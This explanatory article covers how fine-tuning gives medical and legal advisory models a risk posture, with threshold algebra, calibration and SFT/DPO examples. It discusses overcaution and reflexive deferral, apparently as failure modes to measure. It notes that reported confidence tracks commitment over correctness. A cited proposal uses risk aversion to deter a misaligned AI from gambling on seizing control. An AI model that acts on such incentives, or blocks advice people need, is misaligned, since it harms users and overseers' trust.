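# Fine-tuning a fixed risk posture into medical, legal and other advisory models

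## Probabilities, error costs and the threshold for acting

Language models now give advice on symptoms, contracts and other matters where the right answer is often uncertain. A model's risk posture describes which kind of error it tends to risk in doubtful cases, and how strongly. A developer can spell out the posture in the instructions that accompany each question, or build it in by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on selected examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers from which it computes its answers. A medical model might learn to send patients to hospital in doubtful cases, and a legal model might learn to advise clients against pursuing doubtful claims. Researchers have measured risk postures mostly in medical triage and monetary gambles, and seldom in models fine-tuned for a profession.

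Suppose a fifty-eight-year-old man has had a tight feeling under his breastbone since breakfast. It is probably indigestion, but everyone who looks at his case agrees on a 15% chance of an emergency. A clinic in a town, ten minutes from a hospital with free beds, sends him to the emergency department. A clinic on an island might tell the same man to stay, because a nurse can monitor him there and a transfer would leave the island without a helicopter for the afternoon. Both clinics give sound advice. They agree on how likely an emergency is and differ only in how bad each possible error would be.

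Any decision of this kind depends on a probability and on how bad each error would be. The probability is a matter of fact, or at least of evidence, and somebody who follows enough such patients can find out whether 15% was about right. How bad the errors are is a value judgement that follow-up can't settle.

### Deriving the threshold

The town clinic can make two errors. It can send a man who has indigestion (a false positive, at cost $C_{FP}$) or keep a man who is having a heart attack (a false negative, at cost $C_{FN}$). If it sends a hundred patients just like him, 85 make the trip for nothing. If it keeps them all, it misses 15 emergencies. If the clinic counts a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, a cost ratio of 10:1, then sending them costs 85 units and keeping them costs 150, so it should send them. On the island an unnecessary transfer is much more serious,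 and the ratio is perhaps 3:1. Measured in unnecessary transfers, sending the hundred patients still costs 85, but keeping them costs only 45.

For a single patient with probability $p$ of an emergency, the expected cost of acting is $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$ and the expected cost of not acting is $p \times C_{FN}$. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, and a line of algebra turns that condition into

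$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the costs, and for a ratio of $r$:1 it is $1/(1+r)$. At 10:1 the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and at 3:1 it is 1/4, or 25%. The man's 15% lies between the two.

The two clinics give different advice only to patients whose probability of an emergency is between 9% and 25%. Both would advise someone with a 2% chance to stay home and someone with a 60% chance to go to hospital. The advice for the man with the tight chest changes at a ratio of about 5.7:1 (85 divided by 15), so he would get the same advice whether the town clinic used 10:1 or 20:1. A risk posture mainly affects cases with intermediate probabilities, and how much it matters overall depends on how many of those cases there are.

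At 10:1 the clinic acts on something that it believes has only a 15% chance of being true. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) makes the general point that it can be best to act as if one thing were true when another is more probable. Its example is a bank that refuses a large card payment which is most likely honest. In the example, a refusal costs the bank $20 if the customer is honest and gains it $20 if the customer is a thief, while an approval earns 2% of an honest payment and loses all of a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 23%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. The threshold changes with the amount at stake, even though the bank's attitude to risk stays the same.

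Contract review works the same way. Suppose a model estimates an 8% chance that an indemnity clause leaves the client with unlimited liability. Flagging the clause takes up half an hour of a lawyer's time. If the contract is large and the firm considers a missed clause twenty times as bad as a wasted half-hour, the threshold is 1/21, just under 5%, and the model should flag it. In a bulk review of small supplier contracts, where every flag delays a signature and the possible loss is modest, a ratio of 5:1 may be more appropriate. The threshold is then about 17%, and the model should not flag the clause.

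The simple formula assumes that correct decisions carry no harm, which is seldom true. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a surgeon deciding whether to operate on an ovarian tumour as if it were cancer. It measures harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 5 for an unneeded operation, and 15 for a cancer that the surgeon finds and treats, because some of those patients do badly anyway. Operating on a cancer therefore reduces the harm by 80, which is 16 times the harm of an unneeded operation, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. Leaving out the 15 would give a ratio of 19:1 and a threshold of 5%. The "cost" of a missed problem in a cost ratio is therefore best read as the extra harm of missing it compared with catching it in time.

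### Error rates and calibration

Over-triage is advising more urgent care than a patient needed, and under-triage is advising less. Either can result from a good decision. The town clinic is right to over-triage 85 of its hundred patients because missing an emergency there would do much more harm than advising urgent care unnecessarily. The number of over-triaged patients is little help in judging a model without an estimate of how those harms compare.

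Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Wynants and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a statistical model (not a language model) that estimates the risk of cancer from a patient's age, a blood marker and ultrasound findings. The error rates in the table are from their paper, and the cost ratios are calculated with the formula.

| Act above | Cost ratio that gives this threshold | Cancers caught | Benign tumours flagged |
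|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16:1 | 98% | 39% |
| 10% | 9:1 | 97% | 30% |
| 20% | 4:1 | 93% | 20% |
| 31% | about 2:1 | 88% | 15% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 76% | 10% |

Each row shows an operating point, which is the combination of rates of problems caught and false alarms at which a system works. The model is the same in every row and ranks the patients in the same order. Seen alone, the last row could make ADNEX look like a poor model, because it misses a quarter of all cancers there, and the first row could make it look too prone to false alarms. Wynants and colleagues conclude that the threshold is not part of the model and that developers should report results for a range of thresholds. This is harder to do when the model's output is a paragraph of advice instead of a number.

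The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 30% risk, about 30 in a hundred have the disease. Poor calibration leads to wrong advice even when the cost ratio is right. If patients whom a model puts at 15% have emergencies 30% of the time, the island clinic will keep patients it should fly out by its own values. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper, warns that miscalibration causes systematic over- or undertreatment and lists calibration among the properties that evaluators should check first.

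In the ADNEX figures, the 31% threshold produces the fewest total errors on that set of patients, so it would suit someone who thought both kinds of error equally bad. For a calibrated model, the formula puts that person's threshold at 50%. The gap suggests that the model underestimated risk in the middle of the range. The published rates support this, since about six in ten of the women with a stated risk between 31% and 50% had cancer, though this figure is rough because the rates are rounded. Anyone who inferred from the 31% threshold that a missed cancer was considered twice as bad as a false positive would be wrong, because the threshold is low due to the model's errors in estimating risk.

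### Advice without stated costs

A language model given no information about costs still sends some patients to hospital and not others. Its advice changes from "wait" to "go" at some estimated probability of an emergency, $t$, which acts as a threshold whether or not anyone chose it. Solving the formula for the cost ratio implied by this threshold gives $(1-t)/t$ to 1. A model that starts referring patients at 40% behaves as though a missed emergency were one and a half times as bad as a wasted trip, while one that starts at 5% behaves as though it were nineteen times as bad.

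No threshold for acting is neutral, including 50%. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which aim for the largest number of correct answers, use 50% by default. In triage, a 50% threshold implies that sending a man with indigestion to hospital is as bad as leaving a man with a heart attack at home. There is no particular reason for a language model's threshold to be 50%. It depends on how the model happened to be trained, and Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, see little reason to expect the result to suit the clinicians and patients who rely on the model.

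A model may also lack a sharp threshold. It might refer a patient with a 12% risk but not one with a 20% risk, because the second described his symptoms more calmly. In such cases it is useful to speak of an implicit threshold, the decision threshold that best explains the model's choices when nobody has stated one. How well it explains them has to be measured.

Fine-tuning can move this threshold without anyone stating it. The developer collects example consultations, pairs each with the answer it wants, and trains the model, adjusting its weights to make such answers more likely. If the developer's answers advise men with tight chests and a 15% risk to go to hospital, the model will tend to give similar men the same advice. The examples need not include the 10:1 figure, and the developer need not have thought of it.

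An observer cannot tell from the advice alone what the training changed. A model that now refers the man may put more weight on missed emergencies, or it may now estimate his chance of an emergency at 40%, which would justify referral even at the island's ratio. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that different costs can explain the same choice if the beliefs behind it differ. The two cases need different repairs. A model with inflated probabilities will also mislead a reader who asks only how likely the emergency is and intends to weigh the costs himself.

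### Origins in decision analysis

All this is older than language models. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and $H$ the net harm of treating someone who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability exceeds

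$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

which is the same threshold as before, with $B/H$ in the place of the cost ratio.

Pauker and Kassirer extended the model five years later, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), to a doctor who can also order a test, which creates two thresholds instead of one. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats without testing above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two. An advisory model faces a similar choice when it can pass a case to a person instead of deciding, which is called deferral. Suppose that at the town clinic a doctor's review is half as bad as an unnecessary trip and always gets the answer right. Then sending the patient straight away is best only above 50%, keeping him is best only below 5%, and the man at 15% should speak to the doctor.

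Doctors have used the model less than its standing in the literature might suggest. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from those at which doctors act. They offer several explanations. People often do not maximise expected utility. Analysts have also applied the formula where it does not fit, for instance where the "disease" is itself the bad outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, so that the outcome is counted twice, once as a probability and once as a harm. The original model also did not explicitly include the values of the person deciding, though patients differ in how much they mind an unnecessary treatment. The gap matters for fine-tuning because examples drawn from doctors' past decisions reflect the thresholds at which those doctors acted, which may be far from those a calculation would recommend.

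Computer scientists used the same ideas early on, then dropped them for a while. Some of the first diagnostic programs, in the 1960s and 1970s, worked with explicit probabilities. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) reports that one of them averaged over 90% accuracy in diagnosing acute abdominal pain, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. Systems built from hand-written rules then replaced these programs. The best known, MYCIN, advised on bacterial infections and attached a "certainty factor" to each conclusion. It left out how common each infection was, so in effect it treated them all as equally common.

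*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) argued for bringing probability and preference back into expert systems. The same three researchers' 1991 adaptation of the paper calls the strategy "divide and conquer". The analyst asks separately how likely the outcomes are and how much the decision-maker prefers one to another, then calculates the best decision rather than asking an expert for it directly. In their influence diagrams, circles stand for uncertain facts, such as whether the patient has coronary disease, and a single diamond holds the preferences, including the trade-off between length of life, quality of life and cost. A clinic with other priorities could change what is in the diamond without changing the circles. A fine-tuned language model has no separate part for preferences, because the same weights produce both its estimates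 of the facts and its leanings.

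## What "cautious" can mean in a trained model

"More cautious" can describe at least five different changes in a fine-tuned advisory model, and telling them apart requires tests designed for the purpose. The table applies each change to the man with the tight chest, who has a 15% chance of an emergency, and to a few legal questions, including the indemnity clause with an 8% chance of leaving a client with unlimited liability.

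| What the model learned | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold for acting | Sends the man at 15%, where it used to wait for 25% | Flags the clause at 8%, where it used to wait for 17% |
| A preference over outcomes (a utility function) | Sends him from the town clinic but keeps him on the island | Advises trial over a small claim and settlement over a large one, at the same odds |
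| Raised probability estimates | Puts his chance of an emergency at 40% | Puts the chance of unlimited liability at 25% |
| A habit of deferral | Tells him to let a doctor decide | Tells the client that only a lawyer can judge the clause |
| Hedged wording | Still advises rest and an antacid, but adds that it is not a doctor | Still approves the contract, but adds a paragraph of warnings |

### Fixed thresholds and utility functions

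A model with a lower threshold acts on weaker evidence than before. If it learned nothing else, it applies the same threshold everywhere. It sends the man to hospital from the town clinic and also from the island, even when the question explains that flying him out would leave the island without a helicopter.

A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, such as a missed emergency, a wasted trip or an afternoon without a helicopter. If a model behaves as though it compared expected utilities, its threshold depends on the values in each case, so it might be 9% in town and 25% on the island.

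The natural test is to keep the evidence the same, double the stakes and see whether the advice changes. The result depends on which stakes the tester doubles. If a missed emergency and an unnecessary trip both become twice as bad, the ratio of the harms stays at 10:1 and the threshold at 1/11, so even a model that weighs the two harms perfectly should give the same advice. If only the missed emergency becomes twice as bad, the ratio rises to 20:1 and the threshold falls to about 5%. A patient with a 7% chance of an emergency should then go to hospital, but a model with a fixed 9% threshold will still advise him to stay home.

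In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on exam questions. A correct answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the run. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and the confidence they reported hardly changed. But Yamin and colleagues found that capable models did shift their triage advice when the prompt stated how much worse one kind of error was than another, so a failure to adjust on one task is weak evidence about another task. Both experiments used general-purpose models, not models fine-tuned for a profession.

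### Constant absolute risk aversion

Doubling every outcome does change the advice when the utility function is curved. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the function is concave and the agent is risk-averse, meaning that it will accept a sure sum smaller than a gamble's average payout. Several researchers who train risk attitudes into language models use a form called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

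$$u(x) = -e^{-ax}$$

Here $x$ is an amount of money and $a$ sets the strength of the aversion. The utilities are all negative, which does no harm because only comparisons between them matter. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, with $a = 0.01$ per dollar. Its expected utility is

$$0.5 \times (-e^{-1}) + 0.5 \times (-1) \approx -0.684$$

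The coin flip's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the agent values equally, is $-100 \ln(0.684)$, or about $38. For a risk-neutral agent, it would be $50.

A decision about settling a lawsuit has the same structure. Suppose a legal model applies this function to the client's money, with $a = 0.01$ per thousand dollars, and the other side always offers 35% of the claim. To keep things simple, a client who loses at trial gets nothing and pays nothing. The formula then gives these thresholds:

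| Claim | Settlement offer | Trial is better if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $3,500 | 36% |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | 47% |
| $200,000 | $70,000 | 58% |
| $1,000,000 | $350,000 | 97% |

A risk-neutral adviser would use a threshold of 35% in every row. Under CARA, a client with an even chance of winning should take a $100,000 claim to trial but settle a $200,000 one, although the offer is the same share of the claim. The threshold moves from 36% to 97% even though the utility function is fixed. A model with a fixed threshold of 47% would give the same advice on $100,000 claims and different advice on the others. If all the training examples concern claims of about $100,000, they can't determine whether the model learns the fixed utility function or the fixed threshold.

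The "constant" in CARA means that risk aversion does not change with wealth. Adding a sum $w$ to every outcome multiplies every utility by $e^{-aw}$, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, so an agent with a million dollars makes the same choices as an agent with a thousand. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend CARA for an AI system's attitude to its own money and computing power. They hope that a system with bad aims would then prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble on seizing control, and would not grow bolder as it grew richer. Dhoot and colleagues add that the correct choice is easy to score, because it does not depend on what the agent already owns. In a legal model the same property looks like a defect, because a multinational and a self-employed builder would get the same advice about the same $200,000 claim, though only the multinational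 can comfortably afford to lose.

It also matters whose outcomes the function covers. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of hedge fund traders, who are mostly risk-averse about their own income while their employers want them to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money. Similarly, a model could learn to be careful with its own imaginary bank balance but remain indifferent to a patient's risks. It would then give the same advice if the patient's stakes doubled, however well it had done on gambles for itself.

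More risk aversion is not always safer. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates at $a = 0.01$, but at $a = 0.1$ the formula makes stealing the better choice. Dhoot and colleagues therefore included the phrase "risk-averse, not timid" in the description they used to train their models, and they tested for too much caution as well as too little. One of the trained models, a version of Google's Gemma-4-31B, was over-cautious on every gamble close to the point of indifference. It may have learned to prefer certainty instead of learning the intended function. A test with only obviously bad gambles would not have revealed this.

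Whether a model has anything like a utility function is an empirical question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Llama model towards a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0045 and recovered 0.0046 from its investment choices. For models without such training, the fit can be poor. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a wide range of utility functions to six models' choices between pairs of gambles. The best-fitting function predicted 94% of one model's choices but only 60% of another's, which is little better than a coin toss.

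### Raised probability estimates

A tester can check whether a fine-tuned model refers more patients only because it now overestimates their risk. The tester starts a fresh conversation, asks only how likely an emergency is, and compares the answer with the model's estimate before fine-tuning and with the outcomes of similar patients. A model that has only lowered its referral threshold should still put the man's risk at about 15%.

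Another check is to state the probability in the prompt. In their study of revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues add a reference probability to some prompts and observe how the decisions change. Suppose the prompt says the man's chance of an emergency is 15%. If a model referred him because it believed the chance was 40%, and its threshold is still 25%, it should now keep him, whereas a model whose threshold has fallen to 9% should still refer him. The same check works for the indemnity clause if the prompt states the 8%.

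Neither check is conclusive, because a model may ignore the number in the prompt, and the estimate it reports may depend on its decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the confidence models state is more closely linked to whether they chose to answer than to whether they were right. A model already inclined to send the man might report a high probability for that reason. Agreement between the two checks is better evidence than either alone.

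### Deferral and hedged wording

Yamin and colleagues treat deferral as a third choice with its own penalty. Like the doctor's review at the town clinic, it is usually justified only at intermediate probabilities. A model that has learned a habit of deferral, however, refers a patient to a doctor whether the chance of an emergency is 2% or 60%.

Varying the probability of serious illness will reveal a model's habit of deferring to doctors, and removing the option to defer then shows the threshold behind that habit. If the question states that no doctor can be reached until Monday, the model has to send the patient to the emergency department or keep him where he is, and its choices across many such patients give its implicit threshold. The tester must first decide what counts as deferral, since a chatbot that says "go to the emergency department" is making a triage decision and also handing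 the diagnosis to someone else.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares models on legal research questions where they can either pick a court's holding to support a point or abstain because none of the holdings offered fits. Jev, a model designed to return probabilities that match outcomes, picks a wrong holding least often, but it also abstains on about one in four questions that do have a correct holding. This may be a good trade-off, because a wrong citation can reach a court filing and lead to sanctions, while an unnecessary abstention means a lawyer has to spend time looking something up. The trade-off is a bad one if a firm bought the tool to save that time.

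An answer can also both give advice and recommend a professional, which is not strictly deferral. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) therefore record the two separately in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They put questions drawn from 65 court cases to 23 chatbots and classed 58.4% of the responses as containing content that only a lawyer may provide, whether or not the response also mentioned a lawyer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports on 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Of these, 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified. The recommendation appeared in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, and still in 66% of answers to clinicians.

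Disclaimers, like hedged wording, make an answer sound more careful without changing the action it recommends. To detect this, a tester can have someone write down only the action each answer recommends, then compare the lists from before and after training. Wording can also become less careful while the answer stays similar. Escher and colleagues asked several models whether shouting "I resign" at a manager and walking out counts as a resignation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, both leaned towards yes, but the older model began "I am not a lawyer", while the newer one assumed that the user was in California and went straight to the answer.

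Medical disclaimers have also nearly vanished. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% by 2025. We can't tell from that drop whether the models became any slower to send people to hospital. Answers without disclaimers can also be incomplete. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored answers to low-risk health questions separately for deflection, disclaimers and missing content. Five mainstream models almost never deflected or added disclaimers, but they left out important information, and more of it when the question used less medical vocabulary.

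### Naming the feared error

A legal model that always advises against suing is cautious about legal costs but reckless about lost claims. Suppose a hundred clients each have a claim worth $100,000, a 30% chance of winning, and legal costs of $20,000 whether they win or lose. If they all follow the advice, they save $2 million in costs and give up thirty awards worth $3 million in total. These errors are hard to see because nobody finds out which thirty clients would have won, whereas advice to sue would have produced seventy aggrieved clients with legal bills. Not suing may still be right for a client whom a $20,000 loss would ruin, but the model gives the same advice whatever the client's finances.

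A medical model that sends everyone to hospital protects each patient from a missed emergency but fills the ward with people who did not need to come. Some of the harm falls on patients already in the waiting room, who don't appear in the user's question. No finite ratio between the harm of a missed emergency and the harm of an unnecessary visit justifies this policy, because sending every patient, however low the risk, requires a risk threshold of zero.

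People would call both models cautious, yet the medical model acts at any probability and the legal model never acts. Less extreme versions differ in the same way. The town clinic's cost ratio is 10:1. A legal model that recommends suing only when the chance of winning is above 80% has a cost ratio of 0.25:1, which means it treats missing a valid claim as a quarter as bad as filing a wasted lawsuit.

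Yamin and colleagues avoid the word "cautious". They call a triage model "safety-prioritized" if it mainly avoids missed emergencies and "resource-prioritized" if it mainly avoids unnecessary referrals. Even these labels can mislead, since unnecessary referrals can overcrowd an emergency department and make it less safe for the people waiting there. Calling a model "cautious" without naming the error it should avoid leaves unclear even whether its threshold for acting is high or low.

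## How fine-tuning puts a risk posture into a model

A developer can train a risk posture into a model using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, a score that penalises one error more than another, or a written description of the character the model should have. Only the score requires the developer to put numbers on the errors, and even then the trained model can weigh the errors in a different ratio than the developer intended.

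### Example answers

Training a model to reproduce example answers is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question, $y$ is the example answer, $\phi$ is the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training set. Suppose the example answer is that the man with the tight chest should go to hospital. The loss is 0.92 if the model gives that answer a probability of 40%, and 0.11 if it gives it 90%.

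Nothing in this formula refers to the cost of an error. The costs enter through the labels, as in this invented training set of seven patients with chest pain:

| Patient | Chance of an emergency | Town doctor | Island doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 24, heartburn after a curry | 1% | Stay | Stay |
| Aged 35, pain when coughing | 4% | Stay | Stay |
| Aged 50, ache after moving furniture | 7% | Stay | Stay |
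| Aged 58, tight chest since breakfast | 15% | Go | Stay |
| Aged 63, pressure when climbing stairs | 20% | Go | Stay |
| Aged 60, pressure spreading to the left arm | 35% | Go | Go |
| Aged 66, crushing pain and sweating | 70% | Go | Go |

The training data contain only the descriptions and one doctor's advice, not the percentages. The town doctor's threshold for sending patients is between 7% and 15%, which implies a cost ratio between about 13:1 and 6:1. The island doctor's threshold is between 20% and 35%, which implies a ratio between 4:1 and about 2:1. Neither doctor wrote down a ratio, but a model that learns to reproduce one doctor's advice will behave as though it were using that doctor's ratio.

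The two doctors disagree about only two patients. If the developer removed the three patients between 7% and 20% because their cases were ambiguous, the doctors' labels would be identical and would fit any ratio from 24:1 down to about 2:1. The fine-tuned model would still advise the man at 15%, but the labels would no longer determine its advice.

Doctors also disagree about identical patients. If the answer is "go" in 70 of 100 examples like the man's and "stay" in the other 30, the loss is lowest when the model gives "go" a probability of 70%. The model would then tell about 70% of such men to go if it samples its answers, and all of them if it always gives its most probable answer.

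Labels based on hindsight give the model a different risk posture, although they look more objective than a doctor's advice. Suppose the developer waits to see what happened to a hundred such men, then labels the 15 who had emergencies "go" and the other 85 "stay". SFT brings the probability of "go" to 15%, so a model that gives its most probable answer tells all hundred to stay home. It sends patients only when an emergency is more likely than not, which is a cost ratio of 1:1. If the developer includes each emergency ten times to give the model enough examples, there are 150 "go" labels against 85 "stay" labels, and the model sends everyone. It now sends patients whenever the true risk is above 1/11, as it would with a cost ratio of 10:1, although the developer may have thought of the duplication as routine data preparation.

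The SFT loss adds up over every token (a word or part of a word) in the example answer, but the decision in a 200-token reply may depend on only a few of them. Most of the training signal therefore concerns wording and tone, so a model can pick up a cautious doctor's tone well before it learns to refer patients when such a doctor would.

### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to the same question, one marked as preferred. In a pair for the man with the tight chest, the preferred answer might send him to hospital and the rejected one might tell him to rest. The loss is

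$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \left(\log \frac{p_\phi(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\phi(\bar{y} \mid x)}{p_{ref}(\bar{y} \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the preferred answer, $\bar{y}$ is the rejected one, and $p_{ref}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model as it was before DPO. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the gap between them grows. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy, and a small $\beta$ lets it move further.

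DPO can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. When there are only two possible answers and a share $q$ of the pairs prefers "go", the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{ref}}{1-p_{ref}} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

with $p$ as the new probability of "go". Suppose the original model said "go" 40% of the time and 70% of the pairs prefer "go". With $\beta = 0.5$, training to the minimum brings the probability to 78%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 99.97%. SFT on the same split would have stopped at 70%. Developers usually stop training before the minimum, so real shifts are smaller, but a technical setting can still affect how firmly a model takes one side of a question that divided the doctors.

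A preference pair also doesn't record how much worse the rejected answer is. Unless the developer repeats some pairs or weights them more heavily in the loss, a pair where resting might kill the patient counts the same as one where going to hospital would waste an afternoon.

### Training towards a chosen utility function

Wang and colleagues fitted utility functions to six models' choices between gambles. They also chose a utility function, used it to label thousands of gambles, and trained the same six models on the labels. They suggest that in practice a developer would obtain the function by surveying the person or company that the model serves.

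Each question offered two gambles, each with two possible payouts and stated probabilities. The chosen function gave each gamble an expected utility. Labelling included some randomness, so the label could favour either gamble in a near-tie but almost always favoured the one with the higher expected utility when the difference was large. The six functions ranged from strongly risk-averse to risk-seeking. Two were CARA functions, and three were from a related family, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which aversion depends on the proportion of wealth at stake. The sixth came from prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, here $500.

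The six models were small, with seven or eight billion weights each. All training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the models on gambles not used in training. The second column gives the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between $100 and $400, calculated from each function. The "oracle" column shows how often the chosen function predicts the labels, which is below 100% because of the randomness in the labels.

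| Target function | Coin flip is worth | SFT | DPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, 2 | $176 | 66–94% | 86–92% | 99% |
| CRRA, 1 | $200 | 78–86% | 85–92% | 94% |
| CRRA, 0.71 | $214 | 78–89% | 86–94% | 97% |
| CARA, 0.1 | $246 | 58–97% | 88–96% | 99% |
| Prospect theory | $256 | 77–87% | 85–93% | 95% |
| CRRA, −5 | $356 | 75–94% | 94–98% | 99.9% |

A risk-neutral agent would value the coin flip at $250, so the CARA function with coefficient 0.1 is almost risk-neutral. Even so, two models matched it on only about 60% of gambles after SFT. DPO was more reliable, beating SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target, and its worst result was 85%.

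The comparison may overstate DPO's advantage over SFT. According to the appendix, the SFT labels followed the random rule, but the preferred answer in each DPO pair was the option with higher utility. If so, DPO had cleaner data, and some of its lead came from the labels instead of the method. DPO also did badly in a different experiment by Dhoot and colleagues, who trained models with 600 pairs on low-stakes gambles. On larger stakes, most of the models stayed close to where they had started.

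Accuracy on random gambles is also an imprecise measure of risk posture. When one gamble in a pair is clearly better, most of the six functions rank it higher, so a model can score well on those pairs without having learned how much risk aversion its developer wanted.

Wang and colleagues also tried putting up to 40 labelled gambles in the prompt instead of training on them, but accuracy did not improve with more examples. Telling the same models to be cautious investors made them more risk-averse on a standard questionnaire, so prompting could shift their choices in a general direction but not set a precise degree of risk aversion. These were small models, and larger ones may learn more from examples in a prompt.

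### Labels from a single physician

Researchers have also used SFT and DPO on clinical tasks, but to make models more accurate, not to give them a risk posture. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B, on several tasks. One was to classify patients' messages to Stanford clinics by whether they were urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should handle them. They applied SFT, then DPO with the wrong category as the rejected answer.

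The models' scores on the test messages were as follows:

| Task | Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or not | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Urgent or not | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Physician or assistant | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Mistral's score on choosing between physician and assistant rose from 0.49 before training to 0.66 after DPO. Accuracy on open-ended medical exam questions also rose, from 28% after SFT to 36% after DPO for Llama3 and from 33% to 40% for Mistral. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT is enough for tasks with explicit rules, while tasks with more abstract criteria, such as triage, benefit from training that contrasts right and wrong answers.

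Their scores are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms in a single number and give both the same weight. Suppose 50 messages are urgent. A model that misses 10 and raises 10 false alarms has an F1 score of 0.80, and so does a model that misses 2 and raises 22 false alarms. The models have very different postures, and someone choosing between them on F1 alone would have no reason to prefer either. (Savage and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity, which do separate the two errors, in an appendix.)

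One physician labelled all the messages, so any cost ratio in the labels is that physician's. The team also left out ambiguous messages, which is a sensible way to get reliable labels but has the same effect as removing the patients between 7% and 20% from the invented training set. Doctors with different cost ratios would probably agree on the messages that remain. The trained models must still sort ambiguous messages, and how they do so depends partly on what they learned before fine-tuning.

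### Scores and rubrics

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The developer can therefore specify directly how much worse one error is than another. For example, an unnecessary trip might score −1, a missed emergency −10, and a correct decision 0. These are the town clinic's penalties, so training favours "go" for the man whose risk is 15%. Unless something constrains it, training continues until the model almost always says "go", rather than stopping at the proportion in a set of labels as SFT does.

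The method works least well near the threshold. At a 10% risk, "go" averages −0.9 and "stay" averages −1. Because "stay" scores 0 for most patients and −10 for a few, the program needs many similar cases to detect this 0.1 difference and learn which answer is better. The posture is easiest to learn for patients to whom both clinics would give the same advice.

The weights in a rubric can be harder to recognise as a cost ratio. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained four small models to refuse harmful medical requests without refusing harmless ones. A harmful request might be for help falsifying patient records, and a harmless one might be for an explanation of how doctors decide on referrals. The trade-off is similar to the one in advising a patient whose symptoms are doubtful, though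 the problem is different. Answering a harmful request is like missing a problem, and refusing a harmless one is like taking an unnecessary action.

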